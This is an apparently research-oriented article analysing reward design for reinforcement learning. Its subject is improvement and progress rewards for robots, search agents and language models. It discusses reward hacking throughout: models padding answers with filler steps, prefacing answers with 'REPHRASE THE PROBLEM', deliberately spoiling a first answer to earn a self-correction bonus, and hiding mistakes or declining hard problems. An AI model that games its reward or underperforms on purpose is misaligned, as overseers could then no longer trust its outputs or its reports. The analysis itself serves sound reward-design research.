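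The agent can also go back without a penalty when it needs to, for example to leave a dead end. A reward that penalizes every retreat discourages such detours until the agent has learned that they lead to more reward overall.

Pleines and colleagues' reward for exploration works in much the same way. The agent earned 0.005 points for each square it entered for the first time in an attempt, so it gained nothing extra by walking up and down the same path. They also gave the agent a small map of the squares it had already visited. Without a record like this, the agent would be unable to tell whether a step would earn points, because entering a square earns them only the first time.

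A reward given only once can still do harm. When Pleines and colleagues multiplied the exploration reward by ten, the agents did little but explore and avoided battles to save steps. Only 4% of attempts beat the first major opponent, compared with 99% under the normal reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change the route an agent prefers, even though the agent can't collect it repeatedly.

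Wang and colleagues had language models write rewards for agents that fetch keys and open doors. They treated an average reward above 0.5 combined with a success rate below 20% as a warning sign that an agent was collecting rewards repeatedly. They then gave the warning and other training results to the language model, which rewrote the reward. On one task, the success rate rose from 2.3% with no extra reward to 97.6% with rewritten rewards. The warnings probably account for only part of the improvement, because a fixed list of common mistakes produced much of it.

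A best-so-far reward also limits what an agent can earn from random variation. Suppose an agent takes a test 100 times without learning anything, and its scores are normally distributed around a constant average with a standard deviation of 5 points. Rewarding every rise since the previous test would give the agent about 280 points in total. A best-so-far reward would give it about 12.5, which is still more than it deserves because it hasn't improved.

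The larger weakness is that the agent has no reason to keep what it has achieved. Once a machine has run at level 10, the agent earns nothing for keeping it there and loses nothing if it falls to 0. If upkeep takes any effort, the agent does better to neglect the machine. If a storm knocks the machine down to 4, restoring it to 10 also earns nothing, because 10 is not a new best.

One way to restore the incentive is to let the reward go negative below the record, as *COBALT* does for computer programs. The agent then loses 6 points at every step if it leaves a machine at 4 after a best of 10. But with this change, setting some records loses the agent more reward than it earns. Suppose the agent can hold the machine at 8 indefinitely but can reach 10 for only a single step. Setting the record of 10 earns 2 points, but the agent then loses 2 at every later step, a discounted total of 198 with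 γ = 0.99, so it does better to stay at 8.

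## Progress rewards for robots and for reasoning steps

A program can count passed tests or read a creature's health from a game's memory. It can't directly measure the progress of a robot halfway through opening a drawer, or of a language model halfway through a mathematical argument. Engineers therefore train a second model to estimate the level at each moment and reward the change in its estimate. An agent can then earn reward either by making real progress or by misleading the estimator. Training methods also rescale rewards before using them, which can stop gains and losses from cancelling.

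### Judging a robot's progress from pictures

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* builds an estimator for simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer. It relies on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The program picks random pairs of images from the robot's attempts and asks the model which one is closer to a goal described in words. A second network then learns to give each image a score r that agrees with these answers. A lead of 1 in the score means a 73% chance that the model prefers that image. The potential squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 0.9:

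Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r(s)))

The robot receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, plus 1 point for reaching the goal.

This form limits the damage from a wrong estimate. Suppose a gripper in front of the camera makes a closed drawer look open, and the potential rises from 0.1 to 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the robot gains about 0.69 by moving its gripper there, loses 0.008 at every step while it waits, and loses about 0.70 when it moves away. After discounting, it gains nothing by hovering or by moving back and forth. If the estimate itself were the reward, hovering forever would earn a discounted total of 80 points. RL-VLM-F, which this system builds on, does use its learned scores as the reward, so it needs more accurate answers from its vision-language model.

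A separate danger is that the robot learns to stop just short of the goal. The potential is zero in the goal state, so the last step earns 1 − Φ(s), and capping the potential at 0.9 keeps this reward above 0.1. A cap of 2 would not change the best policy, but the last step could then earn almost −1, which might teach a robot early in training to stop before the goal.

The paper reports that small vision-language models speed up learning despite their mistakes. Those mistakes can't change which policy is best, but a robot that first learns to block the camera could still waste a lot of training, much as the straight-line potential led agents into the lava.

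### Progress measured by a second solver

For a reasoning problem, a natural level is the chance that the solution so far will lead to the right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measured this chance with a separate solver, which they call the prover. The prover completes a partial solution many times, and the level is the share of completions that end correctly. Each step in the solution then earns

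progress = prover's success rate after the step − its success rate before the step

If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2.

The prover has to differ from the model being trained, because ordinary training on final answers already credits a step for changing the model's own success rate, and rewarding that change again adds nothing. The prover also can't be very strong or very weak. It would then succeed from almost any step or almost none, so its success rate would barely differ between good steps and bad ones.

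One convenient prover is the model itself with K tries, which succeeds if any try is right. If the model's chance of success on one try is q, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with 30%. With four tries, the chances become 34% and 76%, so the gap more than doubles. With 32 tries, they are 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap almost disappears. Setlur and colleagues found that four tries worked best when they used progress to guide a search for solutions.

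Completing every partial solution many times would be slow, so they trained another model to predict the prover's success rate. They then trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Adding progress to the reward for correct answers raised accuracy by more than 7%, and the smaller model learned about six times as efficiently.

In this method, a fall and a recovery don't cancel, because the training never adds them together. It credits each step with

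model's own chance of success after the step + α × progress

where α is a weight. A step that spoils the solution loses credit, and a later repair earns credit only for the repairing step. Sabotage-then-repair therefore has no appeal. The drawback is that the method can discourage a useful detour. With α = 5, the value chosen for the smaller model, consider a step that raises the model's own chance by 20 percentage points but lowers the prover's by 5. It gets 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 compared with a step that changes neither.

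Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's success rate itself instead of the change in it. In several training runs, the model learned to start its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, it rephrased the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Rephrasing barely changes the prover's chance of success, so it earns almost no reward for progress but a high reward when the success rate itself is rewarded.

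Subtracting the earlier success rate is only a training baseline here, because that rate is the same for every step the model could take next. Setlur and colleagues note that the rewards with and without this subtraction would be equivalent if training compared every possible step. In practice, training samples only a few steps, and the extra noise was apparently enough to make the model settle on rephrasing.

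### Padding answers with easy steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme version of the problem. An estimator scored each step between 0 and 1 for whether the solution was correct so far, and the model received the sum of these scores plus a reward for the right final answer. Its answers kept getting longer, until some lines contained only a word or an emoji. One answer had five sensible steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then a long run of lines such as "Step ready", which scored 0.12. Because every line added to the sum, the total reached 146.42.

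The table gives the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems. It scored 24.9% before this training.

| Reward added to the one for a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| Sum of step scores | 11.2% after one round |
| Sum of normalized step scores | 29.7% after two rounds, 12.4% after five |
| Clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Differences between adjacent scores | 30.7% |
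| Clipping, then differences | 31.4% |

The fifth row's method, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step before the final answer keeps its full score. This is the reverse of an improvement objective, because the reward is positive when the score falls. It works because training credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step on, and that sum equals the step's own score, however many steps follow. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give rewards of 0.7, −0.6 and 0.8, and the sums are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8.

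The cancellation is exact only without discounting. If γ is below 1, each later step subtracts about (1 − γ) times its score, which favours shorter answers.

Delta also leaves a small incentive to pad. A filler line that scores 0.12 gets 0.12 in credit, while the final step gets none beyond the reward for a correct answer. Adding the filler reduces an earlier reward by 0.12, but training does not count that reduction against the filler. The formula could therefore, in principle, lead the model to keep putting off its answer, but Gao and colleagues' training with Delta remained stable.

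Clipping closes the gap by subtracting a threshold from each score and turning any positive result into zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad steps get a negative reward. Low-scoring filler then earns less than finishing, which may be one reason the combination did best. Used alone, clipping may lead the model to write too few steps, because adding a step can never increase a solution's reward.

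Later surveys describe both problems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites reports of trained models that write extremely few steps or add many correct but unnecessary ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists meaningless repetition and overly short steps among common forms of reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues' results are strong evidence that rewarding differences between step scores can prevent padding, but weaker evidence that step scores are worth using. On five other models, adding clipped differences to a reward for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.7 percentage points.

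Delta credits steps in much the same way as the level reward that made Setlur and colleagues' model rephrase every question. The difference in weights may explain why Delta worked and the level reward failed. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer five times the weight of a step score, whereas Setlur and colleagues, in their preferred settings, gave the step term three to five times the weight of the outcome.

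### Information gain for search agents

A search agent answers a question by looking things up over several turns. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, rewarded each turn for making the model more confident in the known correct answer. If that answer has L tokens (words or parts of words), the confidence p after a turn is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to them, and the reward is

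pₜ − pₜ₋₁

If the confidence goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, the rewards for the two turns are 0.3 and −0.1. The reward for the final turn instead depends on how well the words of the agent's answer match the correct one. Because γ = 1, the search rewards add up to the last confidence minus the first, so a temporary dip doesn't change the total.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method (IGPO) scored 58.7 on average across seven sets of questions. Rewarding only the final answer gave 51.9, and rewarding only information gain gave 52.8. Wang and colleagues take the 52.8 as evidence that their reward can't be hacked. It shows that training didn't collapse, but an agent could still lower and restore its confidence along the way and answer correctly.

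The size of the benefit is also uncertain. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested IGPO with a different search engine and counted only exact matches. On questions that needed several facts, IGPO scored 44.9 with one model, against 46.0 for final-answer rewards. With two other models, IGPO was ahead by 0.3 and 0.2.

Before training, IGPO normalizes the rewards from all 16 attempts at a question by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. All turns share the same scale, so a fall and an equal recovery still cancel, but the number of turns can matter. If the mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a turn that changes nothing gets a normalized reward of +0.5. The formula therefore rewards useless extra turns when most searches in a group mislead the model.

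Limiting the size of each reward would more directly stop gains and losses from cancelling out, because the penalty for one large drop in progress could then be smaller than the total reward for several small recoveries.

### A dip that pays after normalizing

Chen and colleagues normalize each turn separately. The first search usually brings the largest gain, so comparing it with later searches makes it look better than it is. They compare first turns only with first turns, second turns with second turns, and so on:

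normalized change = (change − mean change on that turn) / standard deviation on that turn

This is a sensible correction, but it gives each turn a different scale. Suppose eight attempts at a question all begin with a confidence of 0.5. On the first turn, four lose 0.2 and four gain 0.2. On the second, one of the four that fell regains the 0.2 it lost, another attempt loses 0.2, and the other six stay the same. On the third, the attempt that recovered doesn't change, and the changes in the other seven average zero.

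| Turn | Confidence of the attempt that recovered | Change | Standard deviation in the group | Normalized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.1 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | any above 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | | +1 |

The dip and recovery earn 0 points before normalizing and 1 point after. If the attempt had stayed at 0.5 throughout and the other seven had not changed, its normalized total would have been only 0.24.

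A²TGPO sums the normalized changes in confidence from a turn through the last search, divides by the square root of the number of turns included, and then adds a term for the final answer to get the turn's credit. Without discounting, the first turn gets (−1 + 2 + 0)/√3 = 0.58 from the changes in confidence, so this part of the credit rewards a turn that lowered confidence. With a discount factor γ, this part is (2γ − 1)/√3, which is positive for any γ above 0.5.

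The dip yields a positive total only because the group's changes vary more on the first turn than on the second. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the total would be −1. A model might produce a dip by writing down a wrong answer as fact and retracting it after the next search. Training could reinforce this only if it first happened by chance, so the example shows a weakness in the formula, not an observed exploit.

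On the smallest model, separate normalizing raised IGPO's score from 44.9 to 46.3 on questions that needed several facts, and the full method reached 48.1. Accuracy rose even though the rewards no longer cancelled exactly, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the agents learned to create dips.

The full method also lets a single update change the model more on turns with higher normalized gains. At a moderate setting (β = 0.5), a normalized change of +1 widens the limit on the update by 23%, and a change of −1 narrows it by 23%. This clipping applies to the update, not the reward, but it still makes gains and losses count differently. A smaller asymmetry arises when only one attempt lasts until a given turn. The method then sets the normalized change to zero, so a loss of confidence on that turn isn't counted.

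### Other ways to measure information

Some newer methods compare a turn with something other than the previous turn. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the model's confidence after reading the documents it found with its confidence after reading random documents. This isolates the value of the search, but the rewards no longer telescope. If both sides of the comparison include reasoning that lowered the model's confidence, the method doesn't penalize that loss, but it can still reward a search that reverses it.

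*InfoPO* (2026) measures how much feedback affects an agent's next action by hiding that feedback, and rewards the agent for the effect. On average this reward can't be negative, so an agent could earn it for changing a decision and again for changing it back. The method also rewards the outcome, which gives the agent an incentive to finish the task.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a related result for rewards based on how far an agent's beliefs move. Such rewards can favour a series of small updates over a single observation that reveals everything, even though the series reveals less. For example, a belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.5 and up to 0.7 again moves by 0.6 in total, while one that goes straight from 0.5 to certainty moves by only 0.5.

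Rewarding the fall in uncertainty avoids this, because a rise in uncertainty counts as a loss. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proves that these falls telescope, and notes that misleading documents can make a turn's gain negative. But the proof covers an idealized measure, and the paper trains its agent on a different one based on the correct answer.

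Designers can also use information gain without rewarding the agent for it. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to choose which search attempts to train on, while the reward remains 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A dip in confidence might still affect which attempts are chosen, but the agent gets no reward for recovering from it.

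## Paying a model to correct its own answer

A language model that reviews its own work often makes it worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. After each first answer, they told the model that its solution might contain an error, whether or not it did. The first answers were right 52.6% of the time and the second answers 41.4%. The model corrected a mistake on 4.6% of the problems but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

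Training on examples of good corrections helped little, mainly because it taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn that reward either by correcting a mistake or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and their model learned to repeat.

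They therefore added a reward for improvement. Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, and it penalizes the model if its first answers drift away from the original model's, so the model practises on realistic mistakes. The second stage rewards both answers. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns r₁, and the second earns

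r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10.

| First answer, then second | First attempt earns | Second attempt earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

A model that knows the right answer could earn 11 points instead of 2 by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. This is baseline manipulation, and telescoping does not prevent it. A right first answer earns 1 point but reduces the reward for the second attempt by 10, so the model loses only 1 point by lowering the baseline.

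### When a wrong first answer pays

Whether training teaches this trick depends on credit assignment. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's formula. Suppose the first attempt gets credit for its own reward and, discounted by γ, for the second attempt's reward too. Its credit is then

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

If the second attempt succeeds equally often whatever the first answer was, only the first term matters. A right first answer raises the credit when γα is below 1 and lowers it when γα is above 1. With α = 10, getting the first answer wrong on purpose increases the credit once γ is above 0.1. At γ = 1, a right first answer lowers it by 9 points.

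In practice a right first answer makes a right second answer more likely, which works against spoiling. Spoiling then pays only if this advantage is smaller than

(γα − 1) / (γ(1 + α))

With γ = 1 and α = 10, a right first answer earns more reward on average only if the model's second-attempt accuracy is more than 9/11, or about 82 percentage points, higher after a right first answer than after a wrong one. In mathematics, the finished SCoRe model was right on the second attempt about 98% of the time after a right first answer and 14.5% of the time after a wrong one. That difference is about 83 points, so right first answers would have earned only slightly more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the rates were 94% and 32%, so even an ordinary mistake would have earned more on average than a right first answer.

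Those mistakes were unintentional, and many were on problems the model could not solve. A model that can solve a problem but deliberately writes a wrong answer can correct it nearly every time, so being right at first loses almost all its advantage.

SCoRe avoids all this by setting γ to 0. The first attempt gets credit only for r₁, so a right first answer always earns more than a wrong one. The second attempt gets credit for 11r₂ − 10r₁, but r₁ is already fixed by then, so subtracting it only provides a training baseline, like the earlier success rate in Setlur and colleagues' progress reward. With this credit assignment, SCoRe's bonus amounts to a level objective that gives the second answer eleven times the weight of the first, even though it looks like an improvement objective. Because one network produces both answers, training on the second could still affect the first, but the network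 gets no reward for making the first worse.

A designer who wants the first attempt to share the credit can also give it the same improvement bonus, measured from a fixed baseline of zero. A right first answer then earns 11 points instead of 1. Without discounting, the two attempts together earn r₁ + 11r₂, which is 12 for two right answers and still 11 for a wrong answer followed by a right one.

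Kumar and colleagues tried sharing the credit once, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. The product, 0.8, is below the threshold, and the model again learned not to change its answers. None of their reported experiments tested a setting in which spoiling the first answer would increase the reward.

### What the bonus achieved

After training with SCoRe, the model got 60.0% of the MATH problems right on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Without the bonus, it got 60.0% and 62.6%. The gap on the second attempt is nine problems out of 500, a small difference between two training runs. Leaving out the first stage lowered the scores slightly more, to 59.2% and 61.4%.

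On HumanEval, a different Gemini model's first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4% after training, while its second-answer accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. Spoiling would also lower first-answer accuracy, but this fall amounts to two problems out of 164, which shows nothing by itself, and with γ = 0 there was no reward for spoiling.

The way researchers report such results can bring the problem back. The paper's headline gains, 15.6 percentage points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, measure the increase in how much accuracy improved from the first answer to the second. About one point of the HumanEval gain came from first answers getting worse. The accuracy of second answers rose by 23.0 points on MATH and 7.9 on HumanEval.

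Choosing between saved versions of a model raises a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues kept the version with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, its average was 11 times the accuracy of the second answer minus 9 times that of the first. A model with accuracies of 60% and 64.4% would then score 1.68, while one with 50% and 62% would score 2.32 despite being less accurate on both answers. Credit assignment can't prevent this, because the selection happens after training assigns credit.

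### A report of spoiled first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) write in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer gives the model an incentive to make that answer worse, and that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". The report is credible because it counts against their own kind of method. But they don't identify a run or give reward weights or figures, so it doesn't show how often the exploit occurs or how large a bonus is needed to cause it.

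Their paper is about a related skill, which is knowing when to give up an answer under criticism. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question and then argues against its answer in a separate context, without seeing the official solution. It then rules on whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. Its reward has these parts:

- 1 point for a right first answer
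- 0.4 for a correct ruling
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the opposing answer were both wrong
- minus 0.5 for abandoning a right first answer, or for ending on a wrong answer after a right objection

Training gives both answers credit for the whole sum, so it lacks SCoRe's protection and relies on the reward weights to discourage a deliberately wrong first answer. When the ruling is correct, right-then-right earns 2.4. Wrong-then-right also earns 2.4 if the opposing answer was wrong, but only 1.4 if it was right. In training, the opposing answer was right on 38% of the questions that the model had first got wrong. At that rate, a model that deliberately got its first answer wrong and always corrected it would average about 2.0. The published weights therefore favour an honest first answer, but only because the opposing answer is sometimes right.

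One of the paper's comparison runs used weights that favour spoiling the first answer. The reward was only 0.5 for a right first answer, with 0.3 added when the model corrected itself without help. A right answer followed by another right answer scored 1.9, while a wrong answer followed by a right one scored 2.7 if the opposing answer was wrong. But after 150 training steps, the model's first answers were right 70.6% of the time, against 70.9% with the main weights, a difference of one question in 327. This was a single short run, but it suggests that a model does not quickly learn every exploit its reward allows.

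### How far the controls reach

Abbasloo and Cheng try to rule out the exploit as an explanation for their results. Their main control is the accuracy of first answers, before any challenge, averaged over nine question sets. They trained two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| Reward for a single right answer | 54.1% | 37.0% |
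| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 32.9% |

The comparison with the second row is more informative than the one with the first. Training usually improves a model's answers, so a model could spoil some of them and still beat its untrained version. But Self-Disagreement also does about as well as the method in the second row, which gives the model no reason to spoil answers, so much spoiling is unlikely. The model can't tell from the question whether a challenge will follow, so a habit of spoiling would show up in this test.

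In another control, Abbasloo and Cheng checked for a different shortcut, in which the model adopts the opposing answer. The final answer matched the opposing one 69% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, but between 39% and 42% of the time in the versions that rewarded correct rulings. They also checked for badly formatted answers, which made up less than 2% of the total in nearly every version.

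The SCoRe row is harder to interpret. They reproduced its two stages with α = 10 and describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This could mean that each attempt got credit only for its own reward, as in the original, or that the first attempt also got full credit for the second attempt's reward, in which case a right first answer would have lowered the reward by 9 points.

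The Qwen result points to the first reading, because first answers improved by 2 points, almost as much as under Self-Disagreement. On Gemma, SCoRe's first answers were about 4 points worse than those of the other trained versions and varied far more between runs. Spoiling could produce that pattern, but so could the set-up, which held first answers close to the original model's for half of the 100 training steps. Also, about 5% of Gemma's first answers in SCoRe training were unreadable and scored zero. The paper's description does not settle which reading is right.

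### Rewards that leave no profit in spoiling

Other revision rewards from 2026 also let the two answers share credit, but the amounts are set so that a model loses reward by getting the first answer wrong. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from revising answers that were already right. They found that over 90% of revisions by existing reasoning models either confirmed a right answer or failed to correct a wrong one. Their model, SCR, judges its first answer and revises only if it judges that answer wrong.

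In the last stage of training, a right final answer earns 1 point and every revision loses points. The deduction is 0.1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.3 for a revision that leaves the answer wrong, and 0.5 for revising an answer that was already right. Apart from a term for correct formatting, a model that is right at once and stops earns 1, while one that starts wrong and corrects itself earns 0.9. The paper describes the 0.1 as a reward for successful correction, but in the settings it lists, it is the smallest of the three penalties.

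This removes the reason to spoil an answer but creates a reason to hide a mistake. A model that leaves a wrong answer alone earns 0. If it revises and succeeds with probability p, it earns

0.9p − 0.3(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.3

on average, so revising pays only if its chance of success is above 25%. Below that, it does better to judge the wrong answer right and stop. An earlier stage rewards accurate judgements, which may keep this in check, but the last stage does not.

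*VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach with a model that answers questions about videos. The model answers immediately, reasons, and then answers again. A correct first answer earns 0.9 and a correct second answer earns 1.1, with no deduction if the first was already correct. Two correct answers therefore earn 2.0, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 1.1.

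The model can also decline to guess at first. If its second answer is then right, it gets an extra 0.3, for a total of 1.4. A model that is sure to get the second answer right scores higher on average by guessing if its first answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If it already knows the answer, declining loses it 0.6. The bonus rewards the model for admitting that it needs to think, so a deliberately wrong first answer doesn't earn it.

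Adding the bonus raised accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6% on VideoMMMU, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Training barely changed the accuracy of first answers on VideoMMMU (54.6%, against 54.7% for the original model) and raised it by 1.3 to 3.8 points on four other sets.

The table compares the rewards, leaving out points for formatting and assuming that every ruling in Self-Disagreement is correct.

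| Reward | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Does the first answer get credit for the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 2 | 11 | No |
| Self-Disagreement | 2.4 | 1.4 or 2.4 | Yes |
| Self-Disagreement, alternative weights | 1.9 | 1.4 or 2.7 | Yes |
| SCR | 1, or 0.5 if it revises | 0.9 | Yes |
| VideoAuto-R1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | Yes |

### Separate credit for each part

A designer can also keep the rewards but assign the credit separately, as SCoRe does. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method that divides a response into blocks, gives each block its own reward, and uses that reward to reinforce only the words in that block.

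In one of their experiments, a model had to solve a mathematics problem and then state its confidence q that the solution was right. The reward was 1 + log q if the solution was right and log(1 − q) if it was wrong. Because of the confidence term, training often produced a model that gave up on solving the problem, refusing to answer and reporting almost no confidence.

The arithmetic explains why. A model with a chance p of solving the problem, which reports that chance honestly, earns on average

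p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The average reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever p is below about 65%. Refusing to answer and reporting a confidence near zero earns about 0, so the model does better not to try hard problems. If the penalty is instead (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative.

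When Pavlenko and colleagues kept the logarithmic reward but applied it only to the confidence block, the problem went away. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 76.7% of the MATH problems after 1,024 training steps. The original setup was not an improvement objective, but it had the same weakness that SCoRe would have with γ = 1, because the first part of the response got credit for a later reward that was easier to earn after a failure.

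The method also addresses a source of noise in rewards for revision. Many training programs score a response by comparing it with the average of several responses to the same question. Suppose that, under SCoRe's second-attempt rewards, four of eight responses go from right to right and receive 1, two go from wrong to right and receive 11, and two stay wrong and receive 0. The average is 3.25, so the four that kept a right answer score below average, and training makes keeping a right answer less likely. Changing a right answer to a wrong one would get −10, so the error averages out over many samples, but it slows learning.

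Pavlenko and colleagues instead compare each second block only with others that followed the same first-block result. SCoRe's −10r₁ term would then be the same for every response in a comparison and would cancel. They also trained a smaller model to make two attempts at each problem, and its second answers were consistently better than its first.

### Paying a critic for the improvement

The same algebra applies when one model writes a draft and another criticizes it. Suppose the critic's reward is r₂ − r₁, the gain from the draft to the revision. The draft is finished before the critic starts, so r₁ is again only a training baseline. Abbasloo and Cheng instead never reward the opposing role, so the model can't learn to soften its objections to get more reward.

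The writer is a greater concern if it shares the critic's reward. Suppose it earns r₁ for the draft plus w times the improvement. The draft then contributes (1 − w)r₁ to its reward, so once w exceeds 1, a worse draft increases the total if the revision is equally good. SCoRe has the same threshold, with γα in place of w. Rewarding the writer for the quality of its draft and its revision, and only the critic for the difference, removes this incentive within a single exchange, but holding back over many exchanges is a separate problem.

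Over several rounds, a critic can influence the drafts it will later be rewarded for improving. If the designer counts only gains, the critic can earn extra reward by giving bad advice and then correcting it, but not if declines in quality also count against the critic.

If a critic is rewarded for improvement and chooses its own drafts, it can get a low starting point by picking weak ones, without giving any bad advice. Similarly, an editor paid for how much each manuscript improves can earn more by picking the worst manuscripts, without damaging any of them. Assigning drafts at random removes that choice.

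## Learning progress as a reward for curiosity and for teaching

A curious robot chooses what to practise next, just as an editor can choose to work on the worst manuscripts. Engineers often reward such robots for learning progress, which is the fall in a learner's error, or the rise in its competence, over a period of practice. The same measure can be used to reward a teacher for what its student learns. In both cases, a learner or teacher that can cause a period of ignorance can increase its total reward by doing so, if it loses less reward than it later gains.

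### From surprise to progress

Early designs rewarded a robot for prediction error. The robot predicts what each action will lead to, and the worse the prediction, the larger the reward. This works if the robot can eventually learn everything around it, because its errors shrink with practice and it moves on. It fails when events are random, because the errors don't shrink. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that runs into a wall at speed. The bounce depends on details the robot can't perceive, so it never becomes predictable, and the robot may keep crashing. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) cites a better-known case, an agent that gets stuck watching a television that flips channels at random. Rewarding accurate predictions instead can also fail, since the agent may sit in front of a blank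 wall.

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. No learner gets better at predicting random channels, so the error stays high and the reward stays near zero. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer built a version for robots in 2003, but tried it only where the robot had a single activity, such as moving its head and predicting where bright points would appear.

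### Switching from a hard activity to an easy one

Kaplan and Oudeyer's rule compares a robot's expected error in the near future with its error in the recent past, even if the robot has changed activity in between. Suppose the robot has stopped improving both at gripping an object, with an error of 0.1, and at predicting how a person will react to its voice, with an error of 0.9. When it switches from talking to gripping, its error falls by 0.8, so it gets a reward of 0.8 without having learned anything. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that such rewards can be larger than those for real gains in skill, and that the robot will concentrate on sudden changes of activity.

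But the robot can earn the 0.8 again only by going back to talking, which loses 0.8. Each reward is the change in a level, here minus the error, so the rewards telescope and add up to zero over a full cycle. The table gives discounted totals (γ = 0.99) for a robot that starts with the hard activity.

| How the reward treats a rise in error | Switches at every step | Moves to the easy activity and stays |
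|---|---|---|
| Subtracts it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ignores it | 40.2 | 0.8 |
| Rewards it as much as a fall | 80.0 | 0.8 |

Clipping the losses gives a robot that plans ahead a reason to keep switching, which it doesn't have with the signed reward.

A robot that looks only one step ahead has a different problem. It will leave a hard activity, in which it improves by 0.01 a step, for an easy one that gives it 0.8 at once. It then stays with the easy activity, even if it could have mastered the hard one in time, because it would immediately lose 0.8 by going back. It alternates only if something else sends it back, such as the random actions that learning programs use to explore.

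Averaging the errors over time makes no difference as long as the averages slide forward one step at a time, because each error then enters the earlier average as often as the later one, with the opposite sign. But if the designer divides time into sessions of ten steps and compares the first five errors of each session with the last five, a robot that talks for five steps and then grips for five earns 0.8 per session. Its return to talking falls between two sessions, where the errors are not compared.

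### Comparing like with like

Oudeyer and colleagues' remedy, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), compares errors only with earlier errors in similar situations. The robot doesn't know in advance which situations are similar, so it works this out as it explores. At first, all combinations of sensor readings and actions belong to one region. When a region has collected about 250 examples, the program splits it in two along one sensor or motor value, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors, and its learning progress is

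average error 15 tries ago − average error now

where each average covers about 25 tries. To choose an action, the robot looks up the region each possible action falls into and takes the one whose region has recently made the most progress. It ignores this rule and acts at random about a third of the time.

If talking and gripping are in separate regions, one region's list is 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and the other's is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Both show zero progress, so switching between talking and gripping earns no reward.

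The remedy still allows a little false progress, because when a region splits, both parts inherit the old list of errors. If the robot had divided its time equally between talking and gripping, that list averages 0.5. The new gripping region starts from that average, and as errors of 0.1 come in, it appears to make progress of up to 0.24. The apparent progress never reaches the full 0.4 because the two averages being compared share 10 of their 25 tries. The inherited errors drop out after about 40 tries, so each split can produce this false progress only once.

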